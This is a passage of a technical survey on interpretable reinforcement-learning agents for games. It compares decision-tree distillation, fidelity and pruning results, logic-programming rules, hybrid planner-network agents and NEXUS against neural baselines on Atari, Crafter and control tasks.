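*F* = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> 1[π<sub>tree</sub>(*s*) = π<sub>network</sub>(*s*)]

Fidelity is the share of states in which the explanation chooses the same action as the network. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that fidelity and score do not always go together. In Ms. Pac-Man, a set of formulas agreed with the network in 82.9 percent of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with a deep Q-network in only 54.7 percent of states but scored higher than the network. The tree would therefore be a good replacement for the network in play, but it would mislead anyone who used it to explain the network's choices.

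The SILVER method first uses a small convolutional network to compress the screen into 16 numbers. For many recorded states, it calculates each number's Shapley value, its average contribution to the agent's choice across all combinations of the other numbers. It sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions and, for each pair of groups, picks the state nearest the border between them. It then fits a decision tree to the network's actions in these border states. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so the tree learns from 36 states and can have at most 36 leaves. Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. In both games, some trees scored slightly higher than the networks they came from and some slightly lower.

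In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) built decision trees to imitate networks in 13 games. Their program groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects and gives the tree each object's position and speed. The first two columns below show how often the tree chose the same action as the network in games it had not trained on, without and with sticky actions. The last column comes from a separate test.

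| Game | Same action | Same action, sticky | Network changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Breakout | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Pong | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| Seaquest | 99% | 73% | 77% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Boxing | 58% | 76% | 86% |

The near-perfect figures without sticky actions may be partly due to repetition between the training games and the new games. The new games differed only in starting after a few more idle frames, and the emulator is otherwise deterministic. In Seaquest with sticky actions, the tree gave the wrong action in more than a quarter of decisions.

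A stand-in can also predict the network's action correctly while relying on different information. To check this, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the objects that mattered most to a set of 100 trees so that the trees' prediction changed, then showed the altered state to the network. On average, the network changed its action 72 percent of the time. This suggests that the trees and the network rely on many of the same objects. The evidence would be stronger with a control, since altering unimportant objects might also have changed the network's action.

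### Transparent in form only

Anyone can trace a single decision through a tree. A decision takes ten tests in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves and only twelve in one with 4,096. Understanding how the agent plays in general requires reading every test, which at ten seconds each takes almost three hours for the smaller tree and more than eleven for the larger one. The reader would also have to remember how the tests fit together.

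Kohler and colleagues measure these two burdens separately, using the time a computer needs for one decision and the size of the whole policy in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, trees of very different sizes gave almost the same measurements, because the software hid most of the work.

One of their rewritten policies, for Mountain Car, has only three formulas, one per action. For a car at position *p* with velocity *v*, it calculates

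- push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

and takes the action with the highest result. A person can do this arithmetic in a minute, but the strategy is not obvious from the coefficients. Near the bottom of the valley, at *p* = −0.5, the formulas amount to pushing left when the car is already rolling left at more than about 0.009, and pushing right at nearly all other speeds. The policy builds up momentum by pushing the way the car is going.

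The tests in a tree can be just as hard to understand. Emunds and colleagues print the complete Pong tree of the readable agent built by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues. One test subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position, a quantity no player would use. Another leads to "right" whether the answer is yes or no. SILVER's trees are much smaller, but their tests use the 16 unnamed numbers. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and then chooses action 7. Qian and Zhao concede that the features lack explicit meaning. They asked 30 people to work out the tree's action in four states, which tests whether people can follow the steps but not whether they know what the steps mean.

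Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune trees after distillation. Their program plays the game, counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and plays again. If the score falls below a set limit, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half. The check is necessary because a rarely used node may handle an emergency. In a pole-balancing task, a tree with six leaves did as well as one with eight. In a Moon-landing game, the network scored 262, the full 1,024-leaf tree scored 237, a 126-leaf tree scored 164 and a 32-leaf tree scored 206. Scores varied so much from game to game that the apparent recovery at 32 leaves could be chance. Ringer and Tokic did not ask people to read any of the trees.

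### Rules learned by logic programming

Inductive logic programming searches for a short set of logical rules that accounts for recorded examples. People first supply the vocabulary for the rules, so the rules contain no unnamed features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to trained agents, including two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. One resulting rule is to move forward when the robot carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

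The rules cover only part of what the robots do. Veronese and colleagues calculate an activation rate, which measures how often the rules yield the action the agent takes. In the warehouse, the rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent at the end. The measure is lenient, because the rules can yield several actions at once, and a set of rules that always yielded every action would score 100 percent.

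*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for choosing chess moves, learned from 1,297 moves by beginners playing online. The vocabulary for these rules can express a fork, for instance, as a move after which one piece attacks two different squares that hold enemy pieces. The rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, which is a very low standard because chess programs surpassed people long ago. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether players understand such rules or improve by using them.

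### Planners and networks in one agent

Much of a tree deals with small movements, which players rarely want explained. Mixed designs use readable methods for some decisions and networks for others, so the readable part of the agent varies by design.

*Realtime Execution of Automated Plans using Evolutionary Robotics* (Thompson and Levine, 2009) describes an agent for a game inspired by the film *Die Hard*, in which the player rescues hostages from an office building. A classical planner produces the overall plan, such as unlocking a door and leading the hostage out. Prolog rules then select the agent's next action. They can interrupt the plan to fight an enemy and fill in details that the planner leaves out. For example, the planner requires only that the agent be in the same room as a bomb to defuse it, so a rule adds the walk to the bomb. Small neural networks control steering, shooting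 and dodging.

The agent's plan and rules are readable, but its neural networks are not. Without enemies, the agent completed 49 of 50 attempts at five missions. With enemies and other uncertainty, it completed 42 and replanned two or three times per mission on average. Every failure came from the neural layer. The agent got stuck among obstacles once, and an enemy overpowered it in the other failures. Someone reading the plan and rules would know which task failed but not what the network did wrong. The networks came from a tank game and had no training in this one, so better training might have prevented some failures.

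In Núñez-Molina and colleagues' system, a network chooses the next subgoal and a classical planner finds the moves that reach it. A reader can check each move against the subgoal but cannot see why the network chose that subgoal. Labiosa and Hanna's learned switch between reacting and planning has a similar limitation.

### NEXUS

In NEXUS, published in October 2026, Emunds and colleagues use written rules to choose among neural skills. For Seaquest there are three skills (fighting, rescuing divers and surfacing), each a separate network with its own reward. At every step, the rules pick a skill as follows:

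1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

NUDGE, an earlier agent, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions to choose individual joystick movements in the same game, while NEXUS has four rules with four conditions. These counts make NEXUS look simpler than it is because they leave out the networks that steer the submarine. Emunds and colleagues say a reader can see why NEXUS selected a skill and what reward trained it, but not how the skill chooses its moves.

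They also tested a version in which a network chooses the skill and a mixed version in which the rules narrow the options before a network chooses. The ordinary networks were PPO and PQN, a recent variant of the deep Q-network. BlendRL combines joystick rules with a network. The figures in brackets are the number of divers collected in Seaquest and the share of the level completed in Kangaroo. In the altered games, the researchers removed all threats and did not retrain the agents.

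| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no threats | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 (6.7) | 0 (4.7) | 550 (33%) | 150 (33%) |
| PQN | 1361 (4.8) | 0 (4.0) | 950 (47%) | 339 (41%) |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2101 (9.2) | 0 (6.7) | 1889 (71%) | 551 (59%) |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2229 (12.4) | 9417 (41.0) | 1030 (84%) | 449 (52%) |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2186 (10.8) | 2483 (15.3) | 909 (86%) | 675 (72%) |
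| NUDGE | 47 (4.1) | 113 (7.3) | 1522 (110%) | 1967 (102%) |
| BlendRL | 2139 (15.8) | 24,756 (55.6) | 1956 (102%) | 1944 (118%) |

In Seaquest, NEXUS with rules scored higher than both ordinary networks and rescued more divers. Without enemies, the second rule never applies, so the agent goes after divers, whereas the ordinary networks had mostly learned to shoot. In Kangaroo without threats, however, the share of the level the agent completed fell from 84 to 52 percent. BlendRL did better than NEXUS in most columns, but its developers had to define many detailed conditions by hand, and its scores in the altered Seaquest varied enormously between runs.

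In Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft, every version of NEXUS learned five skills at once, including finding water, while PQN concentrated on some of them. When the researchers removed the need to drink, every version of NEXUS performed as well as before or better.

These results depend on the game software giving every agent in the comparison, including PPO and PQN, the exact positions of all objects, which ordinary Atari agents do not receive. When Emunds and colleagues hid 10 percent of the objects and blurred positions by about three pixels, all the agents lost a significant part of their Seaquest score, though NEXUS with written rules still rescued many divers. Training with the same noise removed most of the loss. In Kangaroo, noise did little harm and sometimes helped.

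The ordinary networks were also weak baselines. PPO scored 550 in Kangaroo here, but 13,525 when Blüml and colleagues trained it for the same 200 million frames on screen images from the original console game. NEXUS scored far less than that second PPO agent, but it may well play closer to the game's purpose, since the PPO agent collected its points by punching monkeys.

People also did some of the work that training does for a network. The language model GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for the Atari games from their manuals. The researchers then removed some skills, reordered priorities and set thresholds, such as treating an enemy within 40 pixels as close. For Crafter, they wrote the rewards themselves.

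### Where readability has lowered scores

Many researchers expect a readable agent to play worse, because a large network can represent every policy that a small decision tree can, and many more. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this expectation in a 2019 article that urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. She also argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the black box unnecessary.

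The measured cost depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves before any pruning.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot (Half Cheetah) | 8898 | 5023 |
| Walking robot | 3917 | 1815 |

The tree lost 44 percent of the score for the running robot and 54 percent for the walking one. These robots need finely graded forces at several joints, but each leaf of a tree can supply only one fixed setting. In Lunar Lander, the tree beat its teacher network, possibly because the network had overfitted. A network's greater capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a better policy.

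Kohler and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, distilling networks into about 40,000 small policies of four types: trees, trees whose tests combine several features, linear formulas and small networks. No type was best everywhere, but trees tended to do better than small networks on Atari games and worse on simple control tasks. The policies almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, even with lists of objects as input. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. The average also includes many very small policies, so it does not show that the best readable agent must do worse than its teacher. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its tree programs matched their teachers and that people could edit them.

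Some readable agents have advantages that their training scores do not capture. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network that drives in the racing game TORCS into short programs. The programs could drive more smoothly than the network and generalized more easily to tracks not used in training. The readable agents built by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also lost less performance than other agents when Blüml and colleagues altered the Atari games.

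Video games rarely meet Rudin's condition about meaningful features, because the raw input is a screen. Nearly all the readable game agents above receive object positions from the game's software, from an image-processing program or from memory. SILVER reads the screen, but its features have no names. The drawback of readable agents may therefore lie partly in the work of turning pixels into named objects and writing rules about them. In NetHack, programmers did that work by hand, and their programs outplayed the networks of 2021. NUDGE's developers also wrote its conditions by hand, but it scored only 47 points in Seaquest, about a twentieth of PPO's score.
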